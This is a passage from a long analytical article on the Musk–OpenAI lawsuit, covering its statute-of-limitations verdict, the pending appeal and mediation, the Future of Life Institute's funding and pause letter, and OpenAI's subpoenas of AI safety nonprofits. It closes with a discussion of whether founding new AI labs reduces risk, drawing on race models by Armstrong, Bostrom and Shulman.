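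OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted control, left when he couldn't get it, and sued after OpenAI had succeeded and he owned a competitor. They said his donations had come without specific terms. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world.

The value of the stake is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI had emptied the charity, but not against the claim that OpenAI broke its promises. A trustee who ignores the terms of a trust has breached it even if the trust grows richer as a result. If the jurors had reached the question, they would have needed to decide whether Musk gave money to make a charity wealthy or to sustain a particular kind of laboratory.

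Microsoft's liability depended on what it knew. Musk's evidence included the 2018 remark by Microsoft's technology chief about OpenAI's donors and notes from an October 2020 meeting. At that meeting, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" and how Musk saw what they called "closed openai". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that the investments broke any commitment.

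OpenAI also had a fallback defence, "unclean hands", under which a court can refuse an equitable remedy to someone who has acted unfairly in the same matter. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a competing AI business. He had recruited Andrej Karpathy while still on OpenAI's board, which gave the argument some support. But Musk was asking for the money to go to charity, so rejecting his claim because of his conduct could have punished the charity for its donor's actions.

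The two sides also accused each other of not caring enough about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on it. When Molo asked what Stuart Russell, whose research Musk's 2015 gift had helped fund, could testify about, she said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. She also refused to let the lawyers respond to questions about AI safety from some jurors. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial a "gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company in the same field.

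The judge was right to exclude the question of whether AI is dangerous, because it has no bearing on whether OpenAI held Musk's money in trust. But her decision meant that the trial could not test the belief behind the original donations, that who builds advanced AI, and under what rules, matters for human survival.

### What Musk wanted the court to order

Gonzalez Rogers was to decide the remedies herself, without the jury, and heard the evidence on them separately. Musk wanted her to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also sought hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) gave the amount as $150 billion and said he wanted it to go to a charitable trust. Other reports gave figures as high as $180 billion.

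The damages figure with a known basis is $134 billion, the amount of OpenAI's value that Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, traced to Musk's donations. In a January 2026 filing, Musk put OpenAI's wrongful gains at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion and Microsoft's at $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion, for a total of about $79 billion to $134.5 billion. The larger figures in the press may reflect OpenAI's rising value, which reached $852 billion by the time of the trial, but Wazzan's estimate is the one the judge began to hear.

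Even the $134 billion is about 3,500 times what Musk gave. An early investor in a very successful company can earn a return like that, but Musk was not an investor. Attributing the gain to him requires deciding how much of it came from his early money rather than from Microsoft's $13 billion or the work of OpenAI's staff.

In April 2026 Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. This made it easier for him to say he was defending a charity, and it changed who would pay. The nonprofit owns 26% of the business, so if the business had paid it $100 billion, the nonprofit's shares would have lost about $26 billion in value, leaving it about $74 billion better off. Microsoft, employees and other investors would have borne that $74 billion cost. Musk would have received nothing directly, though xAI would have gained from a weaker competitor.

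### The deadlines

All three claims depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue. The cut-off dates differ because the claims have different time limits and because Musk sued Microsoft later than the other defendants.

| Claim | Defendants | Sued on | Time limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
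| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

The unjust enrichment claim had the shorter time limit because Musk based it on an implied agreement with OpenAI, and California allows two years to sue over unwritten agreements. IBTimes Australia gives November 2021 as the cutoff for the claim against Microsoft, probably because Musk added the company to the suit three years later.

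If OpenAI breached a trust in 2019 but Musk had no reason to realise it until 2023, his suit would have been in time. However, much of what he complained about had been public for years.

| Date | Event | What Musk knew |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the terms of the planned company | He received them privately and did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | He asked Altman to say that he had no financial interest in it |
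| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | The news was public |
| September 2020 | Microsoft obtains an exclusive licence to the model GPT-3 | He called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" |

Musk also said in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", but that Altman and Brockman then reassured him. A suspicion that someone later calms does not necessarily start the limitations period, and Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case on that admission.

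Musk answered the rest by saying that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. In March 2019, Altman wrote to him that the new company's investors understood that they "should never expect a profit". Musk argued that this was misleading because the company's profit caps were so high that they hardly limited anything. He also said he didn't know that the nonprofit had handed over nearly all its technology and staff. He said he understood the breach only when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in January 2023. Law360 dates his realisation to late 2022, which would also be after all three cut-offs.

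This argument is strongest on the transfer of assets, since nobody seems to have told him about it. It is weaker on the caps, because OpenAI had announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. It is very weak on openness, one of the two terms he said he had attached to his gifts. In September 2020, the month of his last rent payment, he wrote publicly that Microsoft's licence seemed "like the opposite of open". If he believed that his gifts required OpenAI to be open, he had good reason to ask questions then, and nearly a year left before the cut-off.

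The 2023 deal also differed less from OpenAI's earlier terms than Musk's case required. Microsoft could receive up to 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, but at first only six times the $10 billion it invested in 2023. That second cap, initially $60 billion, was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $370 billion after ten increases. This growth would weaken the cap each year, and Musk's side treated the deal as the end of the caps. But if the 2023 terms betrayed the charity, OpenAI had arguably been betraying it since 2019. Musk may have taken more notice of the 2023 deal because it was much larger and came shortly after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.

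### The verdict

The lawyers finished their closing arguments on May 14. The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday, May 18, and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. While they deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on remedies. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when a clerk came in to say the jury was ready.

The first question on the verdict form was whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim. The jurors answered yes, and gave the same answer for unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped the remaining questions about those claims. The Decoder (2026) noted from the form that they had answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken its terms, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

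Accounts differ on whether the jury decided the claim against Microsoft. The Daily Journal reported that the jury found for Microsoft on the same ground, while Law360 reported that the jurors never reached the question. Mondaq's description of the verdict form supports Law360. Either way, the judge dismissed the claim along with the others.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted the verdict at once and said there was substantial evidence for it. She had twice refused to dismiss the case on this same ground. Those refusals are consistent with her accepting the verdict, because a judge has to give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts before a trial, while jurors can decide that they don't believe him.

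Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the decision "a substantive one" and said that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. The jurors had to judge what Musk knew and when, so they must have rejected an important part of his story. But they did not have to decide why he waited to sue, and they did not clear OpenAI of misusing his donations.

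The deadline penalizes slow plaintiffs, but it also protects people who make decisions before anyone sues. Between August 2021 and August 2024, Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and many employees took jobs there partly for the shares. They might have chosen differently if Musk had sued in 2020, when he first said in public that Microsoft had captured the company. Undoing the structure would have cost them much more in 2026 than in 2020.

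Musk also said the verdict set a precedent for looting charities. That is an exaggeration, because a finding about when one donor knew certain facts sets no rule about what charities may do with their assets. The January 2026 order is more likely to influence other cases. It doesn't bind other judges, but donors who gave through an intermediary can now cite it when a charity argues that they have no right to sue.

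### The appeal and the claims still open

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A losing party normally has to wait to appeal until the court has dealt with the whole case, and the competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. A federal rule allows a judge to enter a final judgment on some claims early if there is no good reason to delay. According to Mondaq, Musk's lawyers asked for such a judgment on May 19. By mid-August the judge had not granted it, and Musk had filed no notice of appeal in this case. He does not appear to have filed one since.

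Several reports suggest otherwise. The Decoder's headline said in May that Musk "appeals", but the article said only that he planned to. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recorded a notice of appeal that xAI filed in July, but in the separate suit over its former employees. Another judge had dismissed that suit in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The two cases are easy to confuse because both would go to the same appeals court.

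Musk would have a difficult appeal. The judge suggested this herself, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, because the date on which he should have known of his claims is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, since they have not seen the witnesses. Musk would have a better chance if he showed that the judge had applied the wrong legal test, for example by treating a series of breaches as a single one that began in 2019.

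The advisory jury makes Musk's appeal less predictable. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would review the findings of Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the jury's conclusion on May 20. Federal rules require judges who use an advisory jury to state their own findings of fact, so Musk could also argue that hers were too brief. If he won that argument, the court might only send the case back to her for a fuller explanation.

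Even if Musk won completely on timing, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it, and to defend the ruling that he could sue. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said it was "not quite clear" whether the case would ever reach its substantive issues.

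The parties may settle first. On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge from Alabama, as mediator. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that she ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle. If the talks fail, Proctor is to help her manage the remaining claims, especially the antitrust ones. Musk and xAI say OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by discouraging investors from funding them and dealing exclusively with each other for technology and computing power. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further arguments before deciding whether to dismiss them.

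## What the rivalry meant for AI safety organisations

### The pause letter of March 2023

The open letter that Musk signed in the month he incorporated xAI asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to products already on the market, and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation. FLI believed that the leading companies might welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone, and that a promise by all of them would remove that pressure. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also called for new regulators, liability rules for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research.

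MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) noted that the letter turned six months old on September 22. No leading laboratory had paused by then.

Critics accused Musk of wanting his competitors to pause while he caught up. The letter's terms would have suited that purpose, because they restrained only laboratories that could already go beyond GPT-4, which meant OpenAI and perhaps two or three others. A new company could hire researchers, buy chips and train models up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause. The list of signatories described Musk as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, so readers in March could not learn from it that he had also started an AI company. xAI launched in July, according to Futurism.

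FLI's published answers, dated March 31, don't mention Musk, but two of them are relevant to the charge. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories, including Musk, first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI also argued, in reply to a worry about other countries, that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument applies at least as well to xAI, which had barely started. xAI needed about two years to build a competitive model, so a six-month pause that every competitor obeyed would have cut its delay by at most a quarter.

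Musk incorporated xAI 13 days before FLI published the letter, so he had a commercial interest in the pause when it came out. This doesn't prove that he signed for that reason. He had been warning about AI for almost nine years and would probably have signed a similar letter in 2022. Building xAI didn't break the pause either, because the company had no model stronger than GPT-4 in training. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability, also signed, but readers knew about his company and could take it into account. They could have done the same with Musk if he had added xAI to his job titles.

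### FLI's money after 2015

Early news reports on the letter described FLI as funded mainly by Musk's charity, the Musk Foundation, which made it look as if Musk had paid for the letter. That description of FLI's funding had some basis but was badly out of date.

| Year | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk's pledge for research grants | $10 million |
| 2021 | Musk Foundation | $4 million |
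| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $665.8 million in cryptocurrency |
| 2023 | One individual | $600,000 |
| 2024 | Individual and new donors | $85,000 |
| 2025 | Lightcone Foundation | about €38.5 million |

A tax filing revealed the 2021 gift from Musk's foundation to FLI, Alexander (2022) reported in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*. FLI received $4 million, or 2.5% of the roughly $160 million that the foundation gave to nonprofits that year. This equals the part of the 2015 pledge that FLI had kept back for later work, so it may have completed the old gift rather than added to it. Alexander's report, published three months before the pause letter, also described Musk as an adviser to FLI, alongside the actor Morgan Freeman.

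But Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI far more. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, puts his 2021 gift at $665.8 million, about 166 times what Musk's foundation gave that year. FLI probably raised less than that in cash, because selling a large holding of cryptocurrency tends to push down its price. Even so, it no longer needed Musk's money. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's donation as unconditional and says that part of it serves as an endowment. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, almost all of it from the endowment and nearly half of it on grants to other organisations.

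The gifts since then leave little room for hidden support from Musk. InfluenceWatch does not name the individual who gave $600,000 in 2023. Nothing suggests it was Musk, and even if it was, the gift would have covered less than 4% of a year's spending at the 2024 rate. The limit is tighter for 2025, when FLI received just under €38.5 million in donations, all but €20,000 to €40,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026). According to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in Kindora's fundraising database, FLI itself had set up Lightcone that year with a grant of $162.6 million. If so, FLI was mostly receiving its own money back. This fits FLI's statement that it met its 2025 costs from funds that work as an endowment.

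Musk was not on the board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) either, according to a February 2025 copy of its *Our people* page, which lists five members. The board and internal teams decide FLI's policy positions, and FLI says that no donor influences those positions except Jaan Tallinn, who has been on the board since the beginning. FLI also refuses money from large technology companies and from companies trying to build AGI. That rule would exclude a gift from xAI, but its wording doesn't clearly exclude one from the Musk Foundation, which is a charity.

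FLI's safety index is a reasonable test of favouritism, because FLI could have used it to flatter Musk's company. In July 2026 FLI gave xAI an overall F, ranking it behind six competitors. FLI had relied on Buterin's money for years by then, so the grade doesn't show how it would have treated a major donor's company while it still depended on that donor. FLI never faced that situation with Musk, because xAI was founded after Buterin's gift.

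Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is a more current potential conflict of interest for FLI than any of its links to Musk. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and FLI's index ranks Anthropic first. Outside experts set the grades, which gives some protection against bias.

### Critics who found themselves on Musk's side

FLI did have ties to Musk, but they were old. Other organisations came under suspicion because they agreed with part of his lawsuit, even though they had no known ties to him.

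Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was one of the first AI safety organisations drawn into the rivalry. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and it had three full-time employees in 2025. In December 2024 it filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case, supporting Musk's request to freeze OpenAI's restructuring. Its argument, which does not depend on what anyone promised Musk in 2015, was that if AI was about to transform society, the public had a strong interest in keeping it under a charity legally required to put safety and the public first.

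Twelve former OpenAI employees followed on April 11, 2025, when Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief on their behalf, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). They wrote that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI would be breaking faith with employees and donors who had joined or supported it because of its commitments. Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, saying that it made factual claims and did not help her decide the legal questions.

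Less than two weeks after the employees' filing, a wider group published "Not For Private Gain", an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control. Fortune reported that the signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, and Stuart Russell. Lessig also signed. Attorneys general can protect a charity without proving that any donor set conditions, so the request did not rely on the weakest part of Musk's case.

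These critics wanted much less than Musk did. They did not ask the court for $134 billion or for control of OpenAI. OpenAI had moved its staff into the capped-profit company in 2019, so people who worked there afterwards had accepted a profit-making business under a nonprofit. The former employees objected to freeing that business from the nonprofit's control, whereas Musk treated the business itself, as it had developed, as a betrayal. When OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, it gave the former employees much of what they had asked for, at least formally, but Musk continued his lawsuit for another year.

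Other charities, including the San Francisco Foundation, worried instead about whether wealth built up for the public would stay in independent hands. California had faced this question in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and had to leave billions of dollars to new foundations. OpenAI's restructuring did not satisfy the charities because the boards of its nonprofit and its company overlapped. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Giving the nonprofit an independent board would be one way to meet this objection, and it would not benefit Musk or xAI.

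### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI began to investigate whether Musk was behind its critics. It used Musk's lawsuit to send subpoenas to nonprofits. These are legal demands for evidence, which each side in an American lawsuit can send to people outside the case. By October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving one, according to The Verge's article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. It names Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also received one.

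In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The San Francisco Standard reported the visit in September, and Calvin published a fuller account on October 10. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) covers the argument that followed. Calvin said he had held back the details because Encode was working on SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, and he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. The governor had signed the bill at the end of September.

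Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded from Encode. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced all nine requests:

| Subject of the request | Limited to Musk or suspected allies? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg over OpenAI | Yes |
| Messages exchanged with them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
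| Gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| All documents on SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |
| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No, but mainly about Musk's bid |

Meta and its chief executive, Zuckerberg, were on the list because Musk had reportedly tried to involve Zuckerberg in his bid for OpenAI. FLI was also on it, ten years after Musk's gift. OpenAI's lawyers considered a message from Encode to FLI as worth investigating as a message to Musk.

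Kwon said a safety group whose funding was not fully public raised "legitimate questions" by quickly taking Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate narrower ones. OpenAI's outside law firm had told the company that the deputy worked for its usual delivery service and had phoned Calvin beforehand. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

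Part of this is fair, because an organisation that files a brief in a lawsuit can expect questions about who paid for it, and OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to undo its structure. But the request about SB 53 covered every document Encode had on the bill, whether or not it mentioned Musk. OpenAI also had an interest in the bill. In a letter to the governor's office, it had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. OpenAI may not have intended to intimidate Encode, but it demanded a political opponent's private messages about a bill that legislators were still working on.

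Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, had no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Encode objected and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said OpenAI never answered the objection, while Kwon said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, OpenAI asked him for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

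Some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public.

The evidence of a link to Musk was sometimes thin. The chair of CANI, for example, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI took the name as a sign of a connection to Musk. The owners were an elderly couple who denied any connection with him. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, defended the inquiries on broader grounds, saying the public should know whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. That is a reasonable question about any advocacy group, but a backer with shares in Anthropic, for example, would not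 make the group an agent of Musk.

FLI is the only one of the seven with a publicly documented funding link to Musk. His last known gift to it was in 2021, before he first sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI has not published evidence that he paid any of the seven to oppose the restructuring. In April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk himself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. OpenAI has since accused him on a web page of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, but the page names no advocacy group.

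### How agreement with Musk became a liability

OpenAI based its suspicion about who was paying the groups on what they believed. Suppose there are 21 AI safety groups and Musk secretly funds one of them, which is certain to support his suit. If half of the other 20 would support it for their own reasons, 11 groups support the suit, including the one he funds. Learning that a group supports the suit therefore raises the chance that Musk funds it from one in 21 to one in 11. That might justify asking about the group's funding, but the most likely explanation is still that it sincerely holds its position.

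The numbers are invented, but the critics had obvious reasons of their own. People who had worried for years about who would control advanced AI were bound to object when OpenAI proposed to remove a charity's control over it. Hinton, Russell and a dozen former employees took the same view without Musk's money, which makes the inference much weaker.

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI made it easier to believe that groups that agreed with him were working for him. If he had still been only a donor, such a group would have looked like another nonprofit worried about AI. As the owner of xAI, he stood to gain if a court weakened OpenAI, so anyone who made the same argument could look like part of a commercial campaign. A group can deny taking his money, but to prove it, the group would have to open its accounts and perhaps identify donors who expected privacy. Answering a subpoena also takes lawyers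 and time, and Encode had only three employees, while OpenAI was worth about half a trillion dollars.

Musk's suit helped these critics in some ways. None of them could have afforded a case of that size, and it made the founders' emails and Brockman's journal public. But critics could be drawn into the dispute without taking his money or joining his suit. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston, who said that neither he nor the Midas Project had been involved in the case. According to Kwon, the company did so because Johnston had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

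## Whether founding another laboratory makes AI safer

### The argument for joining the race

The groups that OpenAI subpoenaed wanted an existing laboratory to keep its public purpose. Musk has twice helped to found a new one instead, for much the same reasons each time. He believed that somebody would build very powerful AI whether or not he took part, and that the people likely to get there first were careless or wanted the wrong things. He concluded that a developer who understood the danger should try to be at the front. In 2015 the rival he had in mind was Google, and by 2023 it was OpenAI as well.

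The argument needs four premises:

- Powerful AI is coming anyway, so staying out would not prevent it.
- The new laboratory will behave better than its competitors, even when they are close behind.
- The people who care about safety will stay in charge of it.
- Its arrival will not make the others go much faster or take more risks.

In 2015 Musk and Altman also believed in giving the technology away. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't, and that many AIs would likewise restrain a bad one. Musk called it an excellent question that they had "debated quite a bit".

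### The case against giving it away

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his essay less than a week after OpenAI's launch. He imagined a group of rich and powerful people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise atomic bombs, because uranium is scarce. Their physicists find a way for anyone to make a bomb from car parts, although a small mistake in building it destroys half the world. The group sends the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

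He then replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers will join him and give him a lead. If he publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests.

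This argument assumes that AI will be hard to control and will go from modest to superhuman abilities very quickly, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff". He accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. He expected a fast jump because evolution had needed only small changes to get from chimpanzees to people. He thought developers with an AI as clever as a cow might likewise need little more than extra computing power to make it far more capable. AI has improved over years of successive models, which favours Musk and Altman so far, though it doesn't show how fast progress will be once AI does most AI research.

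Alexander was less convincing about monopoly. He thought even a world ruled by Larry Page was a minor worry compared with extinction, but who controls AI may affect whether people survive it. In Isaacson's account, Page saw the replacement of humans as the next stage of evolution, and an owner with that view has less reason to prevent it.

Musk and his co-founders knew about Alexander's essay. The Future of Life Institute reprinted the essay in the same year that it awarded Musk's grants, and around New Year a correspondent whose name OpenAI later blacked out sent Musk a link to it. Sutskever's reply, quoted in Willison (2024), conceded the main point, that publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He proposed publishing less as AI got closer, and Musk replied "Yup". This would stop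 Dr. Amoral from downloading the plans, but it would also make OpenAI another secretive competitor, much like Google, which Musk had wanted to counter.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, and leads shrink. Suppose the leading developer has a working system and needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a two-year lead, it could wait and stay ahead, but with a three-month lead, a less careful developer would overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

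Bostrom quoted Musk's view that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", and he accepted that openness made a takeover by a small group less likely. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep each of them in check. If developers all copy one open design, their AIs may share the same flaw. Even AIs that did balance one another might not protect people. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

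Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and a developer's goals. xAI has done almost the reverse, publishing the weights of older models but not its risk thresholds.

Safety researchers were divided. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for FLI, which she co-founded, thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AI and determine its values. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander partly by arguing that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale. On that view, a careless person with the plans but no data centre could do little. The size of xAI's data centres supports Hibbard's point about computing, but Sutskever was worried about someone who did have the hardware.

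### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, uses a simple mathematical model to describe the conflict between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

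Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005 because the cut makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team still benefits overall, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop at 0.5, where a further cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although each team would have preferred that both stay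 at 0.8.

With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is *µ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller. The table gives the chance of disaster for *µ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
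| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so risks less by cutting safety. Lower enmity makes the race safer because losing matters less to each team. When all the capabilities are known and enmity is at its maximum, the leading team's safety level can be only as high as its lead in capability. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average safety level is a third and the risk is two-thirds.

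Adding teams can also reduce the danger rather than increase it. This can happen when capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that competitors should merge, share discoveries and build trust. Musk instead added competitors when he helped to found OpenAI and then xAI. But he could reply that their model treats all teams alike, whereas he meant to add a more careful team.

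Armstrong and colleagues don't work out that case, but it can be calculated from their assumptions. If a third team joins the two in the example and races like them, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If the newcomer instead keeps its safety at 1 whatever happens, the risk stays at about 50%, because it wins fewer than one race in 25. A careful newcomer of ordinary ability therefore barely changes the risk. Most of the harm comes from a newcomer that promises to be careful and then starts to race.

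The model leaves out some ways a careful laboratory could help, such as by supporting stricter laws or producing safety research that its competitors adopt. It assumes a single race, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from failures. In the model, safety work always slows a developer down, but customers also pay for reliable systems. Nobody can measure *e* or *µ* for Google or xAI, so the percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts.

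### How the premises held up

Google and others were already working on advanced AI in 2015, so someone would probably have built systems like today's without Musk, though not necessarily as soon. When he calls for regulation, Musk also assumes that governments can change the outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly accepts the premise that AI is inevitable. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that closing one AI company would achieve little, because others would buy its chips. He therefore wants an international treaty that would put the chips used for large AI systems under supervision. If he is right, governments acting together could stop AI even though no single company can, and a billionaire worried about AI would do better to campaign for the treaty than to build a laboratory.

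Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that founders will behave better than their competitors. He writes that if others could talk Musk out of his optimism, "he wouldn't be running an AI company". Among wealthy people who consider starting a laboratory, those who think the control problem is nearly hopeless stay out, so those who go ahead will tend to underestimate it. This is a reason to discount founders' confidence, though it doesn't prove that any particular founder is wrong.

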